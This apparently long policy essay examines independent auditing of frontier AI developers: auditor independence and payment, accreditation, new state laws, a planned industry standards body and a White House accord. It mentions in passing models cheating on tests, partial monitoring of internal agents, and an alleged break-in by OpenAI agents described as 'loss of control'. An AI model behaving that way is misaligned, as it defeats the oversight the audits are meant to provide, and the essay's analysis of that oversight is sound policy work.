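**Technical skill.** An audit team needs people who can bring out a model's full ability and notice when it cheats on a test, and people who know how to sample records and question managers. Few people can do both, so a standard should set requirements for the team as a whole. It could require the auditor to state who on the team checked each clause and what relevant experience they have.

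Some evidence about biological weapons or foreign hackers is classified. In the United States, a private organisation can get security clearances for its staff only if a government agency or an already cleared contractor sponsors it. Most audit work requires only background checks and secure equipment. For work that requires a clearance, the team could bring in one cleared specialist and state in its report which conclusions depend on that person.

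A standard for auditors' financial independence should count all the income a firm gets from the developer it audits, as well as any shares in the developer that the firm or its staff own. Suppose a firm earns $20 million a year, including $1 million from auditing a developer and $6 million from helping the same developer sell AI to banks. The audit fee is only 5% of the firm's income, but losing the developer as a client would cost it 35%.

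**Independence of staff.** Auditors who recently worked for the developer may have to judge their own work or that of friends, and those who hope to work there have a reason to be lenient.

**Liability.** An auditor should be liable for damages if it signs a report it knows is false or claims to have made checks it never made. A contract that limits those damages to the auditor's $500,000 fee is a weak deterrent when the harm could reach $50 million. But unlimited liability for honest mistakes might lead careful auditors to refuse the work or write reports too vague to be wrong. A reasonable compromise is to limit liability for honest mistakes but not for deliberate or reckless falsehoods.

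Anthropic proposed its own definition of independence in June 2026. *SB 813* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes the definition, under which the evaluator should have no financial interest in the developer and its reviewers should have no major conflicts of interest. Evaluators would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise mostly publish what they liked, including concerns about the developer's conduct. This freedom to publish is valuable, but the quoted definition does not specify whether an audit fee counts as a financial interest or which conflicts are "major".

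### The candidates compared

| Candidate | Technical skill | Security | Money and staff | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research non-profits, such as METR | Strong on models, less experienced in auditing whole companies | Own controls; clearances need a sponsor | Donations can reduce dependence on developers, but staff may move between the two | Few assets to pay damages |
| Accounting, consulting and security firms, such as Accenture and Schellman | Strong on records and controls; may have to buy in model testing | Established procedures, and some firms have cleared staff | Paid by the developer, sometimes with other contracts too | Assets, insurance and a reputation to lose |
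| Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute | Strong on dangerous capabilities, but short of staff for full audits | Best access to classified information | No need for developers' fees, but open to political pressure | Hard to sue |
| A new industry body | Depends on whom it hires | Would have to build its own | Developers would probably provide most of the money | Undecided |

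None of these candidates does well on every criterion, so a mixed team looks best. A large firm could sign the report and accept liability for it, a non-profit could test the models, and a government institute could advise on classified matters. The firm would need enough in-house expertise to understand the non-profit's results and challenge them before signing.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) works on the rules for such audits but does not carry them out. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI and lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, launched it in January 2026. Kahn (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff over two years. Its advice on standards is more credible because it does not compete for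 audit contracts. But its donors include current and former employees of frontier developers, as well as the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that writes standards for AI and has an interest in demand for audits.

### Who pays

In most industries the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. This is simple, and the cost falls on the company that creates the risk. But the auditor then depends on the goodwill of the company it is judging.

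California's new law on auditors, SB 813, deals with part of this problem. Auditors that want a state designation may charge market rates, but may not accept terms that make their pay depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but the auditor may still worry about losing next year's contract. Suppose the audit is worth $1 million a year, and the chance of losing the contract is 10% after a favourable report and 50% after a critical one. The critical report then costs the auditor $400,000 in expected income.

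A company can also look for a lenient auditor before it signs a contract. If each of five auditors has an independent 30% chance of passing a borderline company, there is an 83% chance that at least one would pass it. A standard could require the company to disclose every auditor it approached and every one it dismissed. A board committee could hire the auditor for a fixed three years, rather than leaving the choice to the managers whose work is under review.

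Others might pay for an audit or insist on one. Brundage told Kahn that business customers, insurers and investors could demand one. An insurer has good reason to want an accurate report because it pays for covered losses, but only up to the policy limit. If it covers $100 million of a possible $10 billion loss, it has little financial reason to care about the other $9.9 billion.

### The experiment in Gujarat

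The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from a field experiment on pollution in India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013). In the state of Gujarat, plants in highly polluting industries had to choose and pay a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator.

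The experiment covered 473 plants and lasted two years. The researchers randomly selected 233 plants for a new system and left the other 240 with the old one. The new system made several changes at once:

- the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random;
- a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee;
- independent technical staff visited some plants after the auditor and repeated the measurements (a "back-check");
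- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine solid matter in smoke). The back-checks showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors had invented or adjusted them. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a limit. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the differences between plants.

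Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. But the researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much random assignment, central payment or back-checks would have achieved alone.

### How far the result carries over

AI auditors face the same conflict of interest, but the old system in Gujarat was largely corrupt, and there is no comparable evidence of false reports by frontier AI auditors. METR, for example, has published criticism of Anthropic's reasoning. Changing who pays may therefore improve AI audits less than it improved Gujarat's. Gujarat's auditors also measured quantities with a legal limit, and a regulator could punish plants that exceeded it. A frontier AI auditor often has to judge an argument, and there may be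 no regulator to act on the report.

Random assignment is harder with six companies and a few qualified auditors than with hundreds of plants. Every auditor would need to be ready to handle any company's secrets, and might already work for a competitor. A modified version could still work, in which the company rejects one auditor from a list of four and an outside body picks one of the other three at random.

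Central payment is easier to adapt to AI audits. If six companies each paid $2 million a year into a fund, it would have $12 million. The fund could spend $1.8 million on each audit and keep $1.2 million for back-checks. The companies should not control the fund, because they could then put pressure on all the auditors at once.

Back-checks would suit the parts of an audit that someone can repeat, such as test scores and log samples. Suppose an auditor reports 40 checks, five of which it never made. A second team that repeats eight of the 40 at random has a 69% chance of picking at least one of the five. However, two auditors can honestly disagree about whether a safety case is convincing, so accuracy bonuses should apply only to results that a second team can measure.

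### Who checks the auditor

Established industries use accreditation, in which a recognised body examines an auditor's competence and impartiality and then visits the auditor regularly. ANAB accredits certifiers and laboratories in the United States, and UKAS does so in the United Kingdom. Accreditation bodies also review each other under international agreements.

The rules come from the ISO/IEC 17000 family of standards. ISO/IEC 17000 itself defines the terms, and others apply to particular kinds of work:

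- ISO/IEC 17011 is for the accreditation bodies;
- ISO/IEC 17021-1 is for organisations that certify management systems;
- ISO/IEC 17025 is for testing laboratories;
- ISO/IEC 17029 is for organisations that check whether a client's claims are true.

ISO/IEC 42006:2025 adds requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1 for organisations that certify AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001. These include what their auditors must know about AI and how to calculate the time an audit needs. The standard can help a company judge whether its certifier understands AI.

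Certification against ISO/IEC 42001 is much less useful for frontier models, because a developer can be certified without testing its model for dangerous capabilities. ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for certifiers, does not require them to be skilled at eliciting such capabilities or to have access to a model without its safeguards.

An accreditation scheme for frontier auditors could apply the rules for laboratories to the people who run capability tests, and ISO/IEC 17029 to those who check the developer's claims. But a laboratory must show that its methods are valid for their purpose, and no accepted method exists for showing that a model lacks a capability. The accreditation body would also need its own experts, and would have to compete with auditors and developers to recruit them from the same small group.

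Accountants and insurers have started to work together on assessing AI agents. Desai describes a joint offering from the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, and the AI Underwriting Company that combines an established examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests. She adds that better methods alone do not make assessors trustworthy, and wants independent reviews of their work.

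### The laws in California and Virginia

California enacted two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 is about recognising expert auditors, and AB 1405 is about registering anyone who does certain audits.

The text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) requires California's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organisations", AI auditors that have shown expertise in assessing risks and choosing the methods to measure them. The agency must consider whether an applicant has skilled staff, manages conflicts of interest and is free of the audited company's control. It must also write procedures for suspending a designation, for instance after a false statement, a conflict of interest or a lapse in cybersecurity.

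The final law has the agency set criteria for auditors, whereas an earlier version would have created a commission to write safety standards for AI models themselves. The agency must convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts. Hiring a designated auditor is voluntary, but designated auditors must report each year on their methods and on any changes in funding that affect their independence.

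AB 1405 has more detailed rules. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit". A registered auditor:

- may not have an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, though a reasonable audit fee does not count as one by itself;
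- may not audit a system or control that it designed or operated;
- may not assign someone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the company in the previous 12 months;
- must describe the limits of the audit and any important gaps in its access;
- must keep its evidence for ten years, and may not punish employees who report its misconduct.

If an auditor breaks the rules, the agency can remove it after giving it a chance to respond, and can refer the case to the Attorney General. Licensed accountants can meet the reporting and independence rules by following their profession's standards, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

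The law restricts an auditor's past work for a developer more than future work. For example, an engineer who left a developer's cyber team in March 2029 could not audit that team's work until March 2030, but an auditor could start negotiating for a job with the developer the day after finishing the audit. An earlier version of the law banned auditors from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit, and a voluntary standard could restore that rule.

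AB 1405 bans unregistered people from conducting an AI audit only if the audit assesses controls, processes or systems "necessary for compliance with state law". Checking whether a developer follows the safety framework that California requires it to publish would probably count, but an audit against a purely voluntary standard might not. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an overview by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, describes the ban more broadly, as applying to anyone unregistered who conducts an AI audit.

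The registry could also be expensive for small auditors. *AB 1405* (California Senate Committee on Appropriations, 2025) cites the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the programme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The law lets the agency charge fees up to its reasonable costs. If 20 auditors split an annual cost of $5 million equally, each would pay $250,000 a year.

Virginia has so far only ordered a study of whether the state should develop a framework for independent verification organisations. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026), or HB 797, requires the commission to consider how measurable the risks are, what other states do and what a framework would cost. If the commission recommends a framework, it must also examine whether to license the organisations. Its report was due on 1 November 2026.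 An earlier draft, the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 797* (2026), would have provided for these organisations directly in state law.

The study has a budget of $25,000, according to the Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), so it is unlikely to include much new research. Fathom has promoted the idea in both states, sponsoring SB 813 and welcoming the Virginia act. It also helps fund AVERI.

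None of this will help the companies that must hire auditors by the end of 2026. California's criteria could arrive a year later and its registry two years later.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an industry body that could certify auditors sooner. The idea comes from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who in July proposed a US-led body that would vet frontier models before release and slow the industry if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the idea with the other two companies (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*).

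Most other details rest on unnamed sources. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported on 24 September that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The fullest summary of that report is in Chinese, by 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. It lists four planned functions:

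- supporting outside tests of models before release;
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- specifying how developers should carry out the safety promises they have already made;
- certifying independent audit organisations and individual auditors.

The unnamed sources also said the companies were still discussing whether the Authority should test models itself, and how it would share this work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that already tests some models. The companies had not settled who could join. The Authority would define which models need assessment. The first round was not expected to include Meta or many developers of open models, though their models could come under its standards later if they became capable enough. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that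 the Authority's enforcement powers were unclear and that The Next Web had not independently verified the report.

The leadership was also undecided. According to 李's summary, the names under discussion included Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar, former White House advisers under Trump and Biden respectively, and the companies had not yet formally approached everyone on the list. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that the companies had approached both Krishnan and Prabhakar. The possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. If they joined, the Authority would need rules to keep Barnes out of decisions on certifying METR and Christiano out of decisions about OpenAI. The Authority appears not to have launched by early December 2026.

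The plan is weaker than the comparison with FINRA suggests. US law requires most brokerage firms to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. The companies had wanted federal oversight for their body too, but a draft executive order stalled. Without such backing, a developer that disliked a decision could presumably leave. An auditor that lost its certificate could keep working for any company willing to hire it.

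### Objections and replies

One objection is that too few people are qualified. Kahn notes that the companies under audit often hire away people with the skills. Brundage proposes building "dream teams" from accounting firms, security testers, safety non-profits and universities. If each of six companies needs eight specialists for half a year, the audits would require the equivalent of only 24 full-time people. Deeper or continuous audits would need more, but for a basic yearly audit, paying these people enough to stay is harder than finding them.

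Auditors may also have ties to the laboratories or to a movement. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that the Trump administration had been wary of safety reviewers because many had links to effective altruism. This movement tries to calculate how to do the most good, and its supporters generally favour slowing AI development. An auditor with these views might exaggerate a risk, and one with a large consulting contract might play it down. METR has agreed with Anthropic that one risk was very low and criticised the company's argument about another, so its record does not fit a simple bias. Still, auditors should disclose their funders and past employers, and a company could hire two auditors with different backgrounds for its most disputed claims.

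David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, has dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". The criticism has some merit where methods are weak, as in the time-horizon test of GPT-5.6 Sol, whose results METR itself did not consider robust. It is much less convincing for checks that others can repeat, such as whether a filter was running or a jailbreak works. Auditors can best answer it by publishing their methods and separating measurements from judgements. The administration has since moved towards outside assessment, and Trump endorsed it in the accord.

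The last objection is that large companies would write the rules for their rivals. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but asks who writes them and whose interests they protect. Hassabis argues that most of the money has to come from industry, because testing needs highly paid experts and a lot of computing power. That expense justifies asking the companies for money, but not giving them control of the rules.

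Costs could also exclude smaller competitors even if the rules were fair. A yearly fee of $2 million is 0.01% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 4% for one that earns $50 million. The Authority could charge in proportion to revenue, give people from outside the member companies a majority of votes on standards, and let any developer or auditor appeal to someone independent. The September reports mention none of these protections.

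## What holds a company to a voluntary audit

A developer can hire a qualified, independent auditor and then ignore what the auditor finds. Suppose an auditor reports that the monitor on a developer's internal agents covers only 70% of their activity. Covering the rest would cost $3 million and delay the next model by a month. If no law requires the audit, the managers will act on the finding only if they think it is right to do so, or if ignoring it would hurt the company more than fixing the problem.

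### The White House accord

Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.) The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the short text. Each company commits to four layers of controls and audits:

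1. **Internal controls** monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They also keep models from hacking into systems.
2. **An internal team** makes sure that the controls are "operating as intended" and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An independent external auditor or evaluator** assesses whether the controls are operating as intended.
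4. **An independent board committee** receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

Under the phrase "operating as intended", an auditor judges controls against the company's own intentions. If the developer in the example designed its monitor to cover 70% of activity, the auditor could truthfully report no failure. The accord also calls for "robust" controls, but the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, asks who would decide whether they are robust.

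The National Law Review points out that the accord has no penalties, no supervising agency and no duty to publish audit reports. It also leaves open what the board committee must do about a serious finding. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and expected the companies to police each other. Competitors have a reason to expose each other's failures, but they can't do so without seeing the audit reports.

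Administration officials and the companies set the December and January deadlines at a meeting on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to hire an auditor, form its internal team and announce how it will put the internal controls in place, according to CNA (2026). A company can meet the auditing requirement by signing a contract. The January deadline is firm only for the minimum internal standards, since the companies "will aim" to hold the board committee's review by then. They have announced no date for finishing an audit or fixing what it finds.

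OpenAI had already chosen its outside assessors, signing agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked these agreements to the accord. The assessments focus on alignment (whether models behave as intended) and on safeguards during training and internal use. The published descriptions do not include a check of the controls on biological or chemical threats, which the accord also covers.

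In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access for evaluators. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi argues that the November agreements plausibly satisfy the accord but fall short of that pledge. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, adds in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can choose which employees Apollo speaks to and that METR's assessment will be narrower than it had proposed. The agreements still give outsiders much more access than most had before, but OpenAI could offer less than it had pledged without breaking the accord.

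### Customers and government buyers

A company might accept an audit because its customers want one. Desai writes that executives choosing an AI supplier need to know who did the assessment, which safeguards it covered and what it left out. If ten banks each spend $40 million a year with the developer and insist on a clean report, the developer would risk $400 million in yearly revenue by not making the $3 million repair.

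Customers mainly care about risks to themselves. A bank cares much more about whether the model will leak its data than about whether it helps a stranger attack a hospital. The bank may also have only two or three suppliers to choose from, all with similar faults.

Governments can ask for more than other buyers because they buy on behalf of the public. Under a US programme called FedRAMP, a cloud computing provider normally needs an independent security assessment before federal agencies can use its service. A similar rule for AI models would leave audits legally voluntary, but a developer that refused one would lose federal sales. The pressure would be weaker if agencies could waive the rule whenever they urgently wanted the most capable model.

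### Insurers and investors

An insurer can offer a lower premium to a company that passes an audit. Suppose a policy covers $100 million, and the chance of a full claim is 2% a year without good controls and 1% with them. The insurer's expected cost falls from $2 million to $1 million, so it could cut the premium by up to $1 million. An audit that costs $600,000 would then pay for itself. The insurer could also refuse to renew the policy if the company ignored the findings.

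An insurer needs to know how much a developer's controls reduce the risk, and there are few past claims to learn from. Insurers can also refuse to cover AI at all. In late 2025, several large insurers asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI losses from business policies. A rich developer may go without insurance, and then the insurer has no influence over it.

Investors want to know about lawsuits and accidents that could lower the value of their shares. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that Anthropic's prospectus for its share offering warns of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, so a developer that mentions its audits there has a strong reason to describe them accurately.

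But investors also want revenue. If the next model would bring in $1 billion a year, a month's delay would cost about $83 million in revenue, far more than the $3 million repair. Shareholders who expect the public to bear most of the harm from an accident may prefer the earlier release.

### Courts and the measure of care

Someone who suffers harm can sue a company for negligence, but generally has to show that the company took less care than a reasonable company would have and that this caused the harm. A court can compare the company's practices with a technical standard. The Cato Institute suggests that courts might treat the accord itself as the industry's standard, even for companies that never signed it, though this would take time and test cases.

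Following common practice is not a complete defence. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, and most other owners did not supply radios either. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. AI developers therefore can't be sure that agreeing on a weak standard will protect them from liability.

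In a later case, Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it would prevent. Suppose full monitoring costs $3 million and would reduce the yearly chance of a $500 million accident from 3% to 1%. It would prevent $10 million of expected damage a year. The developer might argue that the cost of delay should count too, but it would have trouble explaining why it didn't at least restrict the agents until the repair was ready. An audit report in its files would show that it knew about the fault.

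The same report gives a cautious lawyer a reason to avoid audits or keep them narrow. A company might also hire the auditor through its lawyers and claim that the findings are legally privileged. Legislators could offset this reluctance by giving some legal protection to companies that pass an audit. An early version of California's SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence against some injury claims. But a lenient auditor could then shield a careless company from liability, so the protection should depend on whether the company fixed the problems the auditor found.

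Two cases against OpenAI may show how far existing law applies. A class action claims that the Hugging Face break-in violated a California law on computer access, according to Duball. California also sued in November. The state's attorney general described the break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports. These are allegations, and a court may decide the cases on grounds that have little to do with audits.

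### False claims about safety

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US consumer-protection law, which forbids companies to deceive customers. The Cato Institute notes that the accord could give the FTC grounds to act because the companies made their promises in public. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Trump unveils AI task force* that the FTC's chairman leads the administration's Super Intelligence Force with the director of national intelligence. This connects the accord to an agency that can sue, although the accord's text names no such agency.

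The FTC can act most easily on a claim that is specific enough to be proved false. "We take safety seriously" is almost impossible to disprove, but "An independent auditor confirmed that we monitor all our internal agents" is false if the monitor sees only 70% of the agents' activity. Companies therefore have an incentive to stay vague, which is one more reason a standard should require them to state what the auditor checked.

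Penalties may also come late, because the FTC typically obtains an order against the company first, and fines of more than $50,000 per violation follow only if the company breaks it. If each day counts as a violation, 100 days would cost a little over $5 million, which a large developer could easily afford. The order itself can be a greater burden because it often brings years of supervision. The Cato Institute worries instead that the accord sets no limits on how the government may punish a company, and it mentions export controls that have already restricted Anthropic's models.

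### The threat of a law, and the laws that exist

Companies sometimes regulate themselves to avoid stricter rules, but this incentive lasts only while the threat of such rules is credible. The accord says it may "make sense to codify these steps" later, but Trump opposes federal legislation, and Congress has not agreed on any. The Super Intelligence Force has told developers to report incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported on its start in mid-October, so the 120 days should end around mid-February 2027, shortly after the accord's January milestones.

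Other governments have gone further. Nine governments, including those of France, Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom, signed the Paris Declaration on 9 November with nine companies. The declaration, reproduced in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits signatories to work on a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It also includes a promise of "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with oversight by those authorities and independent evaluation. Developers promise to be able to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use.

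The declaration is more ambitious than the accord, but it has no penalties either. Its promise to support outside evaluation applies "where appropriate" and "consistent with existing practices", so a company could argue that it already does enough. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both documents. Microsoft signed the declaration in Paris, but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists Microsoft's chief executive among those who attended the White House meeting without signing.

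The compulsory route is clearer about consequences:

| | What is checked | By whom | What is published | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Whether controls operate as the company intends | Internal team, and an auditor or evaluator the company chooses | Nothing required | The board committee should ensure repairs; no penalty |
| Paris Declaration | Compliance with standards that national authorities set or recognise | Those authorities and independent evaluators | Non-sensitive findings, in a standard format | No penalty in the declaration |
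| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Whether the developer publishes a safety framework and reports serious incidents | State authorities; no outside audit required | The framework, and information about new models | Fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Whether the developer meets its legal duties, and the model's systemic risk | The AI Office, or independent experts appointed for it | No general duty to publish an evaluation | Demands to add safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model; fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

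The EU can fine a company far more than New York can. For a company with yearly revenue of 20 billion, in dollars or euros, New York's highest fine for a single violation would be 3 million (0.015% of revenue), while the EU's could reach 600 million (3%). The EU can also restrict a model's sale, which might cost the developer more than the fine.

Illinois's SB 315, which requires yearly audits from 2028, comes closest to making the accord's third layer compulsory. Developers then can't skip the audit in a year when they expect poor results, although the quality of the audits will still depend on the criteria and the auditors.

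### Full report, summary or certificate

Most of these pressures depend on someone outside the company, such as a customer, learning the result of the audit. The company could publish the whole report, a summary or only a certificate.

An audit certificate is easy to read but leaves out what the auditor found. Two developers could hold the same certificate even if one had no faults and the other had repaired six serious ones the week before. A summary gives more detail, but other experts need the full report to check the auditor's reasoning, which matters when the conclusion rests on judgement.

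The best argument for secrecy is that details can help attackers. A report that explains how to get around a filter is dangerous until the developer fixes the filter. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that information on computing power and training is commercially sensitive. Staff may also speak more openly to an auditor who won't quote them.

When a company keeps its audit report secret, outsiders have only the company's word that it passed. Companies are also more likely to publish good results than bad ones. Suppose six companies commission audits and three get critical reports. If only the favourable reports appear, readers can't tell whether the other three companies failed or never publish their audits. Companies could prevent this by announcing each audit when it begins, with its scope and a publication date.

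Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, which thezvi quotes, handles part of the conflict well. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but it may not request a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Under a stricter rule for interviews, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. The interview rule protects OpenAI against rumours, but it could also keep an important warning from an employee out of the report when no document supports it.

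Other industries give different readers different versions of an audit report. American accountants produce a detailed report on a company's data controls (SOC 2) for customers and others who need it, and a shorter one for the public (SOC 3). A standard for frontier models could do the same, with a clause such as: "Within 60 days of receiving the final report, the developer shall publish the auditor's summary. The summary shall include the scope, the exclusions, the conclusions, each major nonconformity and whether the developer has corrected it." Any regulator with jurisdiction would receive the full report, as the board does. If a fault is still dangerous after 60 days, the summary could describe how serious it is without explaining how to exploit it.

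### The record of earlier promises

Seven companies made voluntary AI safety commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* explained that these commitments were not binding and covered only future models more powerful than those then available. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced the second group that September, and Apple joined in 2024, bringing the total to 16.

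*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly done. The average was 53%, and the best company, OpenAI, scored 83%. For protecting model weights against theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means that outsiders couldn't tell whether the company had kept its promise. It doesn't prove that the company had no protection, because the researchers could score only public evidence and security teams often keep their work private.

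In May 2024, 16 companies, including some of those mentioned above, pledged at a summit in Seoul to publish how they would measure the risks of their frontier models. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* quotes a British minister as saying that companies had committed not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. METR has since counted twelve developers with published safety policies, so the pledge probably had some effect. Promises to stop have been less durable. For example, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026.

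This record suggests that companies are more likely to keep promises that demand little of them and that others can easily see them keep. Hiring an auditor meets both conditions, so all six companies may well meet the December deadline. They seem less likely to delay a model because of an unpublished finding, since that would demand more of them and be harder for others to see.

### Whether voluntary audits help or delay a law

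Supporters argue that voluntary audits can change as quickly as the technology. The Cato Institute likes the accord because developers can choose an auditor without waiting for the government to license one. If a new kind of attack appears in May, a company and its auditor can add a test in June, while amending a law might take a year or more.

Voluntary audits also train the auditors that a compulsory system will need. If they start in January 2027, they will have a year's experience before the Illinois audits begin. While mistakes have no legal consequences, they can find out which clauses are too vague and how long an audit takes. This seems the strongest argument for starting now, but legislators and other auditors will learn little if the companies keep the results and methods secret.

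Critics reply that the company chooses the test, so it can have its best safeguards audited and advertise the result. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord specifies neither a common auditor nor a single testing method. The planned industry standards might narrow this choice, but the same companies will write them. A fixed minimum scope would help more than better auditors, since even an excellent auditor can't report on systems outside the contract.

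Critics also fear that a voluntary scheme will delay legislation by making the problem look solved. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, argues that only legal liability, regulation and changes to the race between developers will reduce the risks. The evidence on delay is mixed. The federal government has relied on voluntary promises under two presidents without passing a general law on frontier safety, but New York, California and Illinois passed their own laws anyway. Nobody can tell whether Congress would have acted without the promises. One way to avoid delay is to set a date for compulsory audits in advance, as Illinois's law does, so that companies have time to experiment but cannot postpone the duty.

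The accord also faces the same objection as the planned Standards Authority, that large companies will write the rules for their rivals. The Cato Institute generally welcomes the accord but shares this concern, because a court might later apply those rules to a company that had no part in writing them. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller developers had already complained in August about a federal rulebook that the government kept private after consulting the large ones. Publishing draft standards and inviting comments would cost little and would let smaller companies object before a court could apply the rules.
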